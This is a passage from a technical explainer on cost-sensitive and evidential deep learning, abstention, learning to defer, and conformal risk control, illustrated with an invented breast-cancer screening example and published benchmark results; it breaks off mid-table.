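The 2021 version set κ to one divided by the largest cost in the matrix, while the 2024 version used 0.01 throughout. The earlier choice has the advantage that the unit of cost, which should not affect any decision, does not affect training. With a fixed κ, stating the costs in pence instead of pounds makes the extra term a hundred times larger and changes the trained network.

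**EDL(p)** first trains an ordinary evidential classifier, then freezes it and trains only W and b on the full expected cost. The denominator causes no problem here because the evidence is fixed. Sensoy and colleagues freeze the network to protect its accuracy and uncertainty estimates. They warn that, when costs are very unequal, a network trained jointly may too often predict classes that carry a low cost when wrong.

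The following derivation is not in the papers. For a given scan, the prior affects the expected cost only through the sum of each prior count times its label's expected cost. This sum is lowest when all K counts are on the label with the lowest expected cost. With enough data and flexibility, the new head would therefore learn a prior that follows the minimum-expected-cost rule, and adding the evidence could only move decisions away from that rule. Even if all errors cost the same, the counts would gather on the most probable label, although according to the 2021 paper, pignistic and ordinary probabilities should then be equal.

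**EDL(pg)** is for cases where the cost matrix isn't available in advance. The "pg" stands for policy gradient, a technique for learning by trial and error. For each training example, the program draws a label i at random from the pignistic probabilities and observes only the cost of that label. It then adjusts W and b to make the label less likely, by an amount proportional to the cost. In the screening example, the correction for clearing a woman who has cancer has fifty times the weight of the correction for a false alarm, and a correct decision leads to no correction. On average, these steps reduce the same expected cost as EDL(p), but with more noise.

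Sensoy and colleagues simulated random choices on labelled images, where the program could look up the cost of each one. In a hospital, the same procedure would mean sending some women home at random and waiting to find out whether they had cancer.

### The three requirements behind the design

Sensoy and colleagues base the design on three desiderata. They consider these necessary for risk-aware classification in practice, but not sufficient:

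- D1: the output can be interpreted as a Dirichlet distribution with an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.
- D2: developers can transfer knowledge from networks that are already trained.
- D3: developers can combine classifiers that cover different classes.

The method requires D1, but the problem can be solved without it. A classifier that must give one label can apply the minimum-expected-cost rule to calibrated probabilities, because the rule uses only the mean of a Dirichlet distribution. A classifier can also easily satisfy D1 in name only. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) uses a wider definition of evidential classifiers that includes the ordinary softmax classifier. If the evidence for each class is the exponential of its logit and there are no prior counts, the Dirichlet mean equals the softmax output. But the total evidence is then arbitrary, because adding the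 same number to every logit changes the total without changing any probability. Bengs, Shen and their colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that evidential training does not give the total a reliable meaning either.

Uncertainty about the probabilities can matter when the decision-maker has more options or is risk-averse. Even then, it doesn't have to be expressed as a Dirichlet distribution. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) prove that sets of labels are the optimal form of output for one class of risk-averse decision-makers.

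Retraining a large network takes a lot of compute, so being able to apply the method to a trained network (D2) is a practical advantage. The simplest alternatives, temperature scaling and the minimum-expected-cost rule, share this advantage. Sensoy and colleagues are right that many other uncertainty methods, such as variational Bayesian networks, require changes to the architecture.

D3 requires combining classifiers, which is irrelevant to a screening test with two fixed classes. Where classifiers must be combined, a further problem is that some of the costs are missing. Joining a ten-class and a hundred-class network requires a cost matrix with 12,100 entries, but the two original matrices supply only 10,100. The other 2,000 are the costs of confusing a class from one network with a class from the other, and neither prior was trained on them. This problem did not arise in the 2024 fusion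 experiment because its evidential networks did not have cost-trained priors.

The list does not include calibration, so a network could meet all three requirements and still give wrong cost estimates.

### The 2024 experiments

Sensoy and colleagues tested the three methods with LeNet on MNIST and with a larger LeNet on CIFAR-10. Each test set has 10,000 images. The baselines were ordinary cross-entropy training, the cost-sensitive regularisation of Galdran and colleagues, and an evidential classifier with the uniform prior.

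On MNIST, mistaking a digit for a larger one costs the square of the difference, and mistaking it for a smaller one costs the difference. Reading a 3 as an 8 costs 25, while reading an 8 as a 3 costs 5. The researchers compare this to an auction, where overvaluing an item can lead to a ruinous bid. On CIFAR-10, confusing two animals or two vehicles costs 1, mistaking an animal for a vehicle costs 10, and mistaking a vehicle for an animal costs 50.

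The paper reports average misclassification costs without saying what they are averaged over. On MNIST they must be costs per error. At 99.4% accuracy, with a largest cost of 81 in the matrix, the average over all images could not exceed 0.49, but the paper gives 9.23. On CIFAR-10 they could be averages over all images only if at least three-quarters of the ordinary network's errors were vehicles labelled as animals, which is implausible. The table lists both sets of figures as costs per error. Its totals, which are not in the paper, are these figures multiplied by the number of errors in 10,000 images.

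| Method | MNIST accuracy | Cost per error | Total cost | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Cost per error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 99.40% | 9.23 | 554 | 72.1% | 11.39 | 31,800 |
| Cost-sensitive regularisation | 99.35% | 7.47 | 486 | 72.3% | 4.92 | 13,600 |
| Evidential, uniform prior | 99.30% | 7.91 | 554 | 72.8% | 10.37 | 28,200 |
| riskEDL | 99.30% | 3.37 | 236 | 73.0% | 3.07 | 8,300 |
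| EDL(p) | 99.32% | 2.92 | 199 | 72.4% | 2.58 | 7,100 |
| EDL(pg) | 99.28% | 3.02 | 217 | 73.6% | 2.85 | 7,500 |

Cost per error can be misleading. Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) point out in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* that a network can lower it by making extra low-cost errors. Suppose a missed cancer costs 50 and a false alarm costs 1. A screening network that misses ten cancers and makes no other mistakes has a cost per error of 50. If it also raises 90 false alarms, its cost per error drops to 5.9, although the total cost rises from 500 to 590. This effect does not explain the results of Sensoy and colleagues, because accuracy hardly changed. Compared with cost-sensitive regularisation, EDL(p) reduced the total cost by 59% on MNIST and 48% on CIFAR-10.

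The average cost of an MNIST error would be 11.0 if errors were spread evenly over the matrix, and 3.7 if they were spread evenly over the underestimates alone. EDL(p) averaged 2.92, so its errors must have been mostly underestimates, and mostly small ones. EDL(pg) did nearly as well although it received only one cost at a time, and it overtook cost-sensitive regularisation within a few passes through the training data.

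The smaller differences on MNIST are less reliable because each figure comes from only 60 to 72 errors. If errors were spread evenly over the matrix, chance alone would typically change the average cost of 60 errors by about 2. That is more than the gap between cross-entropy and cost-sensitive regularisation, but much less than the gap between cross-entropy and EDL(p). The order of the three new methods on MNIST could also be due to chance.

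Sensoy and colleagues suggest that riskEDL did worse than EDL(p) and EDL(pg) because its joint training has to balance two aims, and one can dominate the other. In particular, the network may become too confident in classes with low misclassification costs. They expect riskEDL to be more competitive when all errors have the same cost.

### Comparison with the 2021 results

The 2021 experiments used the same type of network and the same cost rules, and added FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images. The cost-sensitive baseline was instead a method by Khan and colleagues that uses the entries of the cost matrix as weights in the softmax. The table gives the average misclassification costs.

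| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Cost-sensitive | Evidential, uniform prior | riskEDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.16 | 5.9 | 11.0 | 3.44 |
| FashionMNIST | 8.42 | 6.1 | 10.04 | 3.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.8 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 3.54 |

riskEDL reduced the cost by 42%, 43% and 25% compared with the cost-sensitive baseline. It was also the most accurate method on all three datasets, with 75.0% on CIFAR-10 against 73.0% for cross-entropy. In addition, its entropy was better at separating errors from correct predictions, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.85 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.71 for cross-entropy.

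The two papers report similar results for riskEDL but different results for the baselines. On CIFAR-10, the cost per error of ordinary training was 5.8 in 2021 and 11.39 in 2024, although accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. RiskEDL's reduction in cost per error relative to ordinary training therefore rose from 39% to 73%, mainly because the baseline got worse. Neither paper explains the increase in the baseline's cost or reports how much costs varied between training runs.

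The FashionMNIST costs are also artificial, because the cost of confusing two garments depends on the index numbers of their categories, which are just positions in a list. The networks were also small. The 2021 paper chose LeNet partly because it makes enough errors to study. In 2024, the team also fine-tuned much larger networks, but measured misclassification costs only with LeNet.

### How far the prior can move a decision

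An example that is in neither paper shows the limits of the method. Suppose a network has 30 units of evidence for "no cancer" and 20 for "cancer". With one prior count each, the probability of cancer is 21/52, or 40%. Clearing the woman has an expected cost of 20.2, compared with 0.6 for flagging her. If the second head puts both prior counts on "cancer", the totals become 30 and 22, and the classifier still predicts "no cancer".

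Changing the prior can overturn a label only if the evidence for that label exceeds the evidence for a label with a lower misclassification cost by less than K, which is 2 here. The difference is often much larger. In the fine-tuned networks of 2024, the evidence for a single class could reach about 22,000. Sensoy and colleagues acknowledge that the prior has little effect on a wrong prediction made with very low uncertainty. They want the classifier to choose the most likely class when it is confident and to avoid labels with a high misclassification cost only when it is not. But the confidence required depends on the costs. At a cost ratio of 50 to 1, clearing a woman is the right decision only if the network assigns a probability of more than 98% to her being healthy.

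For losses based on cross-entropy, the formula of Shen and colleagues gives the threshold that the method would have with unlimited data. A woman whose true probability of cancer is q gets evidence of q/λ for "cancer" and (1 − q)/λ for "no cancer", where λ is the penalty weight. With both prior counts on "cancer", the classifier flags her if

q > 0.5 − λ.

At λ = 0.01 the threshold is 49%, barely below the 50% threshold of a classifier that ignores costs. The costs determine only which label gets the prior counts. A hospital that considers a miss as bad as 1,000 false alarms would therefore get the same decisions as one that considers it as bad as ten.

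The loss in the 2024 paper produces less evidence on ambiguous scans, which gives the prior more influence. If the network minimised this loss perfectly, with the penalty at full weight, EDL(p) would flag women whose probability of cancer is above about 19%. riskEDL also penalises the evidence itself, and with κ = 0.01 its threshold would be about 9%. Both thresholds are far above the 2% that the costs require. Raising κ to about 0.08 would lower riskEDL's threshold to 2%, but the developer would have to find this value by tuning. In practice, overfitting would tend to add evidence and raise the thresholds again.

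MNIST and CIFAR-10 were more favourable to the method than screening would be. They have ten classes, so the method can adjust ten prior counts instead of two. The cost ratio between the two directions of error on CIFAR-10 is also only 5 to 1, which makes the correct two-class threshold 17%.

### The missing baseline

Neither paper applied the minimum-expected-cost rule to an ordinary network, or to the frozen evidential network in EDL(p). The second comparison would be especially informative, because the network would be identical and the rule needs no further training. On CIFAR-10, if an ordinary network gives 60% to "cat" and 40% to "truck", the expected cost is 20 for the label "cat" and 6 for "truck", so the rule picks "truck". The rule would therefore probably have achieved some of the savings that Sensoy and colleagues report over ordinary training, without a new method.

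Such a comparison should use the average cost over all images, because cost per error would make the rule look too good. The rule picks the label with the lowest expected cost, which can add low-cost errors that bring down the average cost per error. For example, if a network gives 60% to "9" and 40% to "4", the rule picks "5" under the MNIST matrix, with an expected cost of 2.8, although the network gives "5" no probability.

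Karthik and colleagues tested the rule on two large collections of photographs, using costs that measured how far apart two classes are in a tree of categories. They applied the rule to a ResNet-18 trained with cross-entropy and compared it with five training methods that use the tree. None of the five significantly outperformed plain cross-entropy on average cost over all images, and the rule lowered that cost only marginally. But the rule clearly did best when they compared the top several labels for each image instead of just the top one.

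The gain for single labels is small because of the costs. Karthik and colleagues prove that, with costs taken from a tree, the rule never changes a label with a probability above 50%. In the screening example, the costs are asymmetric and the rule can overturn a "no cancer" label even when that label has a probability as high as 98%, so it could help much more. They also found that building costs into training can worsen calibration. On one collection, the ECE was 1.6% with cross-entropy but reached 59% with one of the specialised losses.

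Other recent work applies costs at decision time. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) leaves a trained scorer unchanged and sets a threshold on its output, for tasks such as blocking unsafe prompts to a language model. *ELC* (2026), an evidential classifier for radar pulses, assigns mass to individual classes and to the set of all classes. It then calculates the best and worst expected utility of each decision and combines them according to a chosen degree of pessimism.

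With this second approach, missing evidence can have a large effect when costs are high. Suppose the mass is 1% on "cancer", 94% on "no cancer" and 5% undivided. Clearing the woman has an expected cost of 0.5 if the undivided mass belongs to "no cancer" and 3 if it belongs to "cancer". Flagging her has an expected cost between 0.94 and 0.99, so a fully optimistic rule clears her and a fully pessimistic one flags her. EDL(p) would clear her however it split the 5%, because "no cancer" would still have at least 94% probability.

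### Later use

No independent replication of riskEDL, EDL(p) or EDL(pg) seems to have appeared by October 2026. Later evidential methods have kept the uniform prior. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) derives its loss for any set of prior counts but sets them all to one. The "risk-calibrated" learning of Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates has almost the same name as the 2021 method, but it reweights ordinary cross-entropy and uses neither evidence nor prior counts. A cybersecurity laboratory at the University of Brescia, where one member of the team works, suggests in its summary of the 2024 paper by Sensoy and colleagues that the approach could help analysts prioritize security alerts, but it reports no test of that use.

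## Abstaining and referring cases to a person

At a cancer probability of 1/51, flagging a woman and clearing her have the same expected cost, 0.98. The hospital can often reduce that cost by adding a third option, in which the classifier abstains and refers the scan to a radiologist. The idea goes back to early machines for reading printed characters, for which Chow (1957) derived the best rule for rejecting a character.

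### Chow's rule with unequal costs

Let d be the cost of referring a case, whatever its true class. The classifier should refer when even the cheapest label has a higher expected cost than a referral:

min Σ p(k) R(k,i) > d,

where the sum runs over all true classes k and the minimum is over all labels i. Chow minimised expected cost using weights chosen in advance for the consequences of each decision, so the approach allows unequal costs. In the best-known version, every error costs 1. The expected cost of the best label is then one minus the confidence, and the classifier refers when confidence is below 1 − d.

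Suppose that a referral has a cost of 0.3 and that the radiologist always decides correctly. Clearing has an expected cost of 50p, which is no higher than the cost of referring when p ≤ 0.6%. Flagging has an expected cost of 1 − p, which is no higher than the cost of referring when p ≥ 70%. The classifier refers everyone in between.

| Probability of cancer | Cost of clearing | Cost of flagging | Cost of referring | Decision |
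|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.10 | 0.998 | 0.30 | Clear |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.30 | Refer |
| 10% | 5.00 | 0.90 | 0.30 | Refer |
| 60% | 30.00 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Refer |
| 80% | 40.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Flag |

No single confidence threshold can produce these decisions, because clearing requires 99.4% confidence and flagging requires only 70%. The equal-cost version of the rule uses a 70% threshold for both, so it would clear a woman with a 10% probability of cancer.

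Referring cases to a person can greatly reduce the total cost. The earlier model gives 1,000 women a probability of 9% and another 9,000 a probability of 0.11%. Its errors cost 1,410 when the hospital flags the first group. Referring that group costs 300 instead of 910, which reduces the total to 800.

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) showed that the optimum system's error rate can be calculated from its rejection rate at each threshold. Suppose all errors have equal costs and a hospital lowers the required confidence from 90% to 89%, so the classifier answers 200 more cases. If the probabilities are correct, between 10% and 11% of those answers are wrong, or 20 to 22 errors. Adding up the errors from each such step gives the total number of errors without any labels.

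This calculation fails if the estimated probabilities are wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule also no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections in that case. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results on remote-sensing images. In cancer screening, for example, a network that halves every small cancer probability would need a clearing threshold of 0.3% instead of 0.6%.

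### Coverage and selective risk

Let a(x) be 1 if the classifier answers case x and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is its average loss on those cases:

coverage = E[a(x)]

selective risk = E[a(x) × loss(x)] / E[a(x)].

The loss can be 1 for every error, which makes selective risk an error rate, or it can come from the cost matrix. To draw the risk-coverage curve, a developer varies the threshold on a score, such as confidence, and plots selective risk against coverage.

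The next table lists five invented cases, with labels chosen by the minimum-expected-cost rule.

| Case | Probability of cancer | Decision | Confidence | Expected cost | Truth | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | Clear | 99.8% | 0.10 | Healthy | 0 |
| B | 1.5% | Clear | 98.5% | 0.75 | Cancer | 50 |
| C | 95% | Flag | 95% | 0.05 | Cancer | 0 |
| D | 80% | Flag | 80% | 0.20 | Cancer | 0 |
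| E | 40% | Flag | 40% | 0.60 | Healthy | 1 |

Ranking by confidence gives the order A, B, C, D, E for accepting cases, while ranking by expected cost, lowest first, gives C, A, D, E, B.

| Coverage | Error rate, by confidence | Average cost, by confidence | Error rate, by expected cost | Average cost, by expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 40% | 50% | 25.0 | 0% | 0 |
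| 60% | 33% | 16.7 | 0% | 0 |
| 80% | 25% | 12.5 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 40% | 10.2 | 40% | 10.2 |

With the confidence ranking, abstaining on the last three cases raises the average cost from 10.2 to 25, because the missed cancer remains among the accepted cases. The example is extreme, since 98.5% of women like B would be healthy. But confidence will generally put such women near the top of the ranking, even though deciding their cases carries some of the highest expected costs. Chow's rule with d = 0.3 refers B and E, which reduces the total cost from 51 to 0.6.

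### A threshold with a bound on error

An error rate measured on held-out cases can be low by luck, especially if the developer tries many thresholds and keeps the best. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, allow for this. The developer states the highest acceptable error rate and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. The algorithm then searches m labelled cases in k rounds, where k is log₂ m rounded up:

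1. Sort the cases by confidence and try the score in the middle as the threshold.
2. Count the errors among the cases above the threshold.
3. Find the highest true error rate at which so few errors would still occur with probability δ/k.
4. If that limit is acceptable, lower the threshold to answer more cases. Otherwise raise it. Repeat with the middle of the remaining range.

Each round's limit on the error rate fails with probability at most δ/k, so all k limits hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. With 5,000 labelled cases and δ = 0.001, the search takes 13 rounds. If a threshold accepts 3,000 cases and 30 of them are misclassified, the observed error rate is 1.0% and the guaranteed limit is about 1.9%.

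On ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv guaranteed an error rate of 2% with probability 99.9% for a network that answered almost 60% of the test images. They counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's five most probable labels.

The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones, and it counts every mistake equally. A hospital could adapt the method by applying it only to cleared women, so that every error is a missed cancer. To guarantee a cancer rate below 0.6% among them, with the same δ and number of rounds, the hospital would need about 1,570 cleared women with no cancers. The limit would apply to the group's average, so women just below the threshold could still have a higher rate.

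### Training the network to abstain

A network can also learn when to abstain. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, train prediction and rejection together. The network has one head that predicts a label, one that outputs a selection weight g(x) between 0 and 1, and a third that predicts labels for all cases. The loss is

α × [Σ g(x) ℓ(x) / Σ g(x) + λ × max(0, c − coverage)²] + (1 − α) × L,

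where ℓ(x) is the first head's loss on case x, c is the target coverage, coverage is the average of g(x), and L is the third head's average loss. The developer sets α and λ. As Rabanser explains, the third head trains on the task without the coverage constraint. It keeps the shared layers learning from cases that the selection head rejects.

Suppose two cases have losses of 0.11 and 2.30. With equal selection weights, their average loss is 1.2. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 reduce it to 0.33, so training pushes the network towards rejecting the second case. Without the coverage penalty, the network could reject all but its easiest cases. The weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a coverage of 50%. If the target is 80%, the shortfall adds 0.09λ to the bracketed term.

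Like Socrates Loss, self-adaptive training gives the network an extra class for abstaining. It keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each training example and shifts probability to the extra class when that average assigns the true label a low probability.

Geifman and El-Yaniv reported that SelectiveNet had consistently better risk-coverage curves than earlier methods. Training a model to reject cases may not be worth the effort, though, because a large 2023 study by Jaeger and colleagues found that plain confidence is often hard to beat. SelectiveNet is also trained for one target coverage, so a hospital may have to retrain it if staffing changes how many cases people can review.

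### The gap to an ideal selector

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real selectors with an ideal one that accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. If the network's accuracy on all cases is a, the ideal selector's accuracy at coverage c is 1 when c is at most a, and a/c above that. In the five-case example, a is 60%, so the ideal selector is 100% accurate up to 60% coverage and 75% accurate at 80%. The gap is the ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy. The confidence ranking has a gap of 50 percentage points at 40% coverage.

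Rabanser and Papernot prove an upper bound on the gap with five terms:

- **Label noise:** errors that even the best possible classifier would make on the accepted cases, because the input does not settle the label.
- **Approximation error:** further errors that the network makes because it falls short of that classifier.
- **Ranking error:** accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases, compared with accepting those on which the network is most likely to be right.
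- **Statistical noise:** chance variation from measuring on a limited number of cases.
- **Other losses:** mainly imperfect training and distribution shift.

The terms do not divide the gap into separate parts, because a badly ranked case can count twice. Suppose the network is always right on half the cases and the other half are coin tosses. If it answers only the coin tosses, its accuracy is 50% and the gap is 50 points. But the noise term and the ranking term are each 50 points, so the bound is 100. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms interact and that a developer cannot always attribute an improvement to one of them.

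They tested the effect of calibration with three networks on CIFAR-100. The table gives the average gap over all coverage levels, in percentage points, followed by the ECE. The figures come from the version of the experiment in Rabanser's thesis and are averages over five training runs.

| Score | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 8.6, 14.2% | 3.3, 5.2% | 3.1, 6.6% |
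| Confidence after temperature scaling | 8.5, 0.8% | 3.3, 4.5% | 3.2, 5.0% |
| Self-adaptive training | 8.1, 11.6% | 2.8, 3.4% | 2.8, 4.6% |
| Ensemble of five | 6.5, 1.9% | 2.6, 2.6% | 2.6, 3.0% |

Temperature scaling almost eliminated the small network's calibration error but reduced its gap by only 0.1 points. If a correction doesn't change the order of the scores, the same cases are accepted at each coverage. With three or more classes, temperature scaling can reorder cases, but Rabanser and Papernot found that this rarely matters. They advise against histogram binning because it creates ties. They also advise against vector and Dirichlet scaling, which made the ranking worse in a 2024 study by Le-Coz and colleagues.

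Ensembles had the smallest gaps because averaging several networks can change the order of the cases. Comparisons between architectures are less informative because a larger network can have a smaller gap simply by making fewer errors. A selector that ranks cases at random has an average gap of −a ln a, where a is the network's accuracy. This gap is 18 points for a network that is 80% accurate and 5 points for one that is 95% accurate.

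The same problem affects a test of the four-billion-parameter version of the language model Gemma 3 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The average gap was 1.8 points on the easiest quarter and 31.6 on the noisiest. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the difference to label noise. However, they identified noisy questions by how well people and language models agreed, so some may simply have been hard.

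Distribution shift also widened the gap. On CIFAR-10, the gap grew from 0.4 points on clean images to 10.6 on the most heavily corrupted ones. It also grew when a network for detecting cancer in tissue images was applied to images from another hospital.

A developer can check for ranking error by training a second, small network to predict the classifier's mistakes from its features. If the second network predicts them clearly better than the classifier's confidence does, the ranking can be improved. On CIFAR-100, the second network predicted mistakes much better than an ordinary network's confidence did, but barely better than an ensemble's. On photographs of 196 types of car, the improvement was consistently small only for the ensemble.

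### Ranking and correct probabilities

If all errors cost the same, a hospital that can refer 10% of its scans can choose the right ones from the order of their scores alone, even if the scores are not accurate probabilities. Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities, because it compares each case with fixed limits. If a network reports a probability of 0.5% for 1,000 women whose true probability is 1%, the rule clears them at an expected cost of 500, although referring them would cost 300.

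Correct probabilities are not enough either. A calibrated model that gives everyone a 1% probability of cancer would refer every woman.

With unequal costs, calibration matters even at a fixed coverage. The expected cost of the best decision rises with the probability of cancer up to 1/51 and then falls, so correcting the probabilities can change which women have the highest expected cost. Suppose a network gives one woman a 0.5% probability of cancer and another 70%. The expected costs are 0.25 and 0.30, so the second woman has priority for referral. If the network's odds of cancer are half what they should be, the correct probabilities are about 1% and 82%. The expected costs are then 0.50 and 0.18, so the first woman should have priority, even though her probability of cancer is still the lower of the two.

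Rabanser and Papernot found that calibration hardly helps, but this finding does not carry over to screening, where misclassification costs are unequal. They say that their analysis assumes equal costs and would need extending to cover unequal ones.

### Learning to defer

So far the radiologist has made no mistakes. Suppose instead that she misses a share m of cancers and raises false alarms for a share f of healthy women. If her time costs 0.3, the expected cost of referring a woman with cancer probability p is

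0.3 + 50pm + (1 − p)f.

The table shows how her errors change the range of referrals.

| Radiologist's miss rate | Radiologist's false-alarm rate | Clear below | Flag above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 70% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.8% | 11% |
| 30% | 5% | 1.0% | 4.1% |

A rule that doesn't account for the radiologist's errors refers far too many cases to her, even if she is good. Most of the excess is at the upper end of the referral range, where missing a cancer is much worse than ordering a needless test.

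People make more mistakes on some kinds of cases than on others. A radiologist may immediately recognize a shadow as a skin fold, yet do no better than the classifier on dense tissue. Learning-to-defer methods account for this by training the classifier on records of the person's decisions as well as the true labels. The classifier then defers on cases where the person is likely to do better, which are not necessarily the cases where it is least certain.

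One such method adds a "defer" output to the network and uses the loss

−log p(y) − s log p(defer),

where s is 1 if the person was right about that training case and 0 if not. If h is the probability that the person is right about such a case and q(k) is the true probability of class k, the best outputs are q(k)/(1 + h) for each class and h/(1 + h) for "defer". The network therefore defers when the person is more likely to be right than its own best label. For a woman with a 10% probability of cancer, the network would be right 90% of the time by clearing her. It defers to a radiologist who is right about 95% of such cases and keeps the case if she is right about 85%.

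This loss treats all errors as equal. If a missed cancer costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the network should not clear a woman with a 10% probability of cancer. The hospital can recover the class probabilities by dividing the class outputs by their sum. It can then compare the expected costs of the network's decision and the radiologist's, using estimates of the radiologist's miss and false-alarm rates for that kind of case. Those estimates require many recorded decisions and go out of date when staff change.

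### When the person does no better

A radiologist's average accuracy can be a poor guide to the value of a referral, because the referred cases are harder than average. If an image does not contain enough information to determine the answer, a person looking at the same image has no advantage over the classifier. Referral may therefore help little where specialists often disagree, as they did about mild eye disease in the data that Galdran and colleagues used.

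Flagging all of the 1,000 women with a 9% probability of cancer costs 910. Referring them to a radiologist with a 5% false-alarm rate costs less only if she misses fewer than about 12.5% of the cancers. Referral is easier to justify if she has information that the network lacks, such as earlier scans, or can order another test. A hospital can check whether referral lowers the cost by measuring her errors on referred cases alone.

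### Unequal abstention between groups

High overall coverage can hide large differences in referral rates between groups. If a classifier refers 5% of 8,000 women in one group and 25% of 2,000 in another, its coverage is 91%, but women in the second group are referred five times as often, with any delay that brings. Jones and colleagues (2021), cited by Rabanser and Papernot, observed that abstention can increase disparities between groups.

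Abstaining can lower a network's accuracy on the people in a group it still classifies. Suppose a network is right about 80 of 100 people in a group, but its confidence is often lower for correct answers than for wrong ones. If it abstains on 40 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, its accuracy on the other 55 people is 73%.

Setting a separate threshold for each group could equalise coverage, but it may raise the expected misclassification cost. If scans of dense breast tissue are more ambiguous, more of those women need a referral, and equal rates would mean clearing some of them at a higher expected cost. The case for equal rates is stronger when the difference arises because the training data contain too few examples of a group. Rabanser and Papernot recommend reporting the gap for each group and documenting what happens to the people a classifier refers.

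An institution could also deliberately make its model abstain on certain people. Rabanser describes a lender that trains its model to be unsure about applicants it does not want. The training moves the model's predicted probabilities for these applicants towards an even split but keeps the correct label slightly more probable, so accuracy stays high. The lender can then send them into a slow review without openly rejecting them. Because the model's accuracy on these applicants is higher than its confidence, an auditor can detect the manipulation with a calibration test if the test data include enough people from the affected group.

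### Limited capacity

Chow's rule does not cap the number of referrals. The average risk among women in Burnside's data is about 1%, which is above the clearing limit of 0.6%. A network that separates cases poorly would therefore refer most women.

A hospital with limited capacity can increase d until it can handle the number of referrals. At d = 0.6, the classifier clears women with a predicted probability below 1.2%, flags those above 40%, and refers the rest. If the probabilities are correct and each referral costs the same, no other way of referring that many women has a lower expected cost.

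The radiologist's workload will still vary. If a developer sets a threshold for 90% coverage using 1,000 held-out cases, the actual coverage will typically differ by about one percentage point, which changes the number of cases referred to the radiologist by about a tenth. A new scanner could change that number much more.

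## Prediction sets with a bound on expected harm

A classifier that is unsure about a scan can also answer with a set of labels, such as "benign lump or cancer". Conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the true label with a chosen probability, even if the network's own probabilities are wrong. An extension called conformal risk control limits the average harm of errors instead of their frequency.

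### Split conformal prediction

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained network and n held-out labelled cases. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure, which works as follows:

1. Choose α, the acceptable chance that a set omits the true label.
2. Score each held-out case by how badly the network did on it, for example as one minus the probability of the true class.
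3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new case, output every label whose probability is at least 1 − q.

With 999 held-out cases and α = 0.05, q is the 950th score. If that score is 0.8, each set contains every label with a probability of at least 20%. If the classifier assigns a scan 70% for "normal tissue", 25% for "benign lump" and 5% for "cancer", the set is "normal tissue or benign lump".

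The set's coverage, the chance that it contains the true label, is at least 1 − α, and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) if no two scores are equal. The guarantee assumes that the held-out cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. Independent cases from one population are exchangeable, but a new scanner can break the assumption.

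This argument does not depend on how good the network is. If the scores were random noise, the sets would be random collections of labels, just large enough to reach 95% set coverage.

Set coverage treats all omissions alike, so it has the same weakness in screening as accuracy. Giving everyone the set "no cancer" would reach about 99% coverage. A class-conditional version avoids this by calculating a separate q for each class, using only held-out cancers for the "cancer" q. Limiting misses to 1% of cancers then requires at least 99 held-out cancers, or about 10,000 examinations at the rate in Burnside's data. With fewer than 99 cancers, the position in step 3 is beyond the end of the list, so every set has to include "cancer".

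### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to other losses. The developer has a setting λ that makes the output more cautious as it rises, for example by lowering the probability a label needs to enter the set. For every case, the loss must never rise with λ, never exceed a known maximum B, and be at most α at the most cautious setting. The rule is to choose the smallest λ for which

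(n/(n + 1)) × (average held-out loss) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

If the cases are exchangeable, the expected loss on the next case is at most α.

To see why, suppose the developer already knew the new case's loss and chose the smallest setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. This choice doesn't depend on which case is new, and each case is equally likely to be the new one, so the new case's expected loss is at most α. Because the developer doesn't actually know the new loss, the rule uses the worst value, B, which gives a setting that is at least as cautious. More caution never raises the loss, so the expected loss is still at most α. If the loss is 1 when the set omits the true label and 0 otherwise, the rule gives the same sets as split conformal prediction.

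Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on software that outlines polyps in images of the gut. The loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that the outline missed, and the target was 0.1. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 held-out images, the average loss was 0.0987 with a standard deviation of 0.0114. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) presents a method that improves any valid procedure of this kind and also assumes only exchangeability.

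### How many cases a severe harm requires

In the screening example, flagging more women prevents misses but adds false alarms, so the loss can include only missed cancers, at 50 each. Suppose the hospital wants the average loss to be at most α = 0.05 per woman screened, which is one missed cancer per 1,000 women. Multiplying the rule by n + 1 gives a limit of (n + 1)α − B on the total held-out loss. The table applies this limit.

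| Largest loss B | Held-out cases | B/(n + 1) | Highest average held-out loss | Errors of size B allowed |
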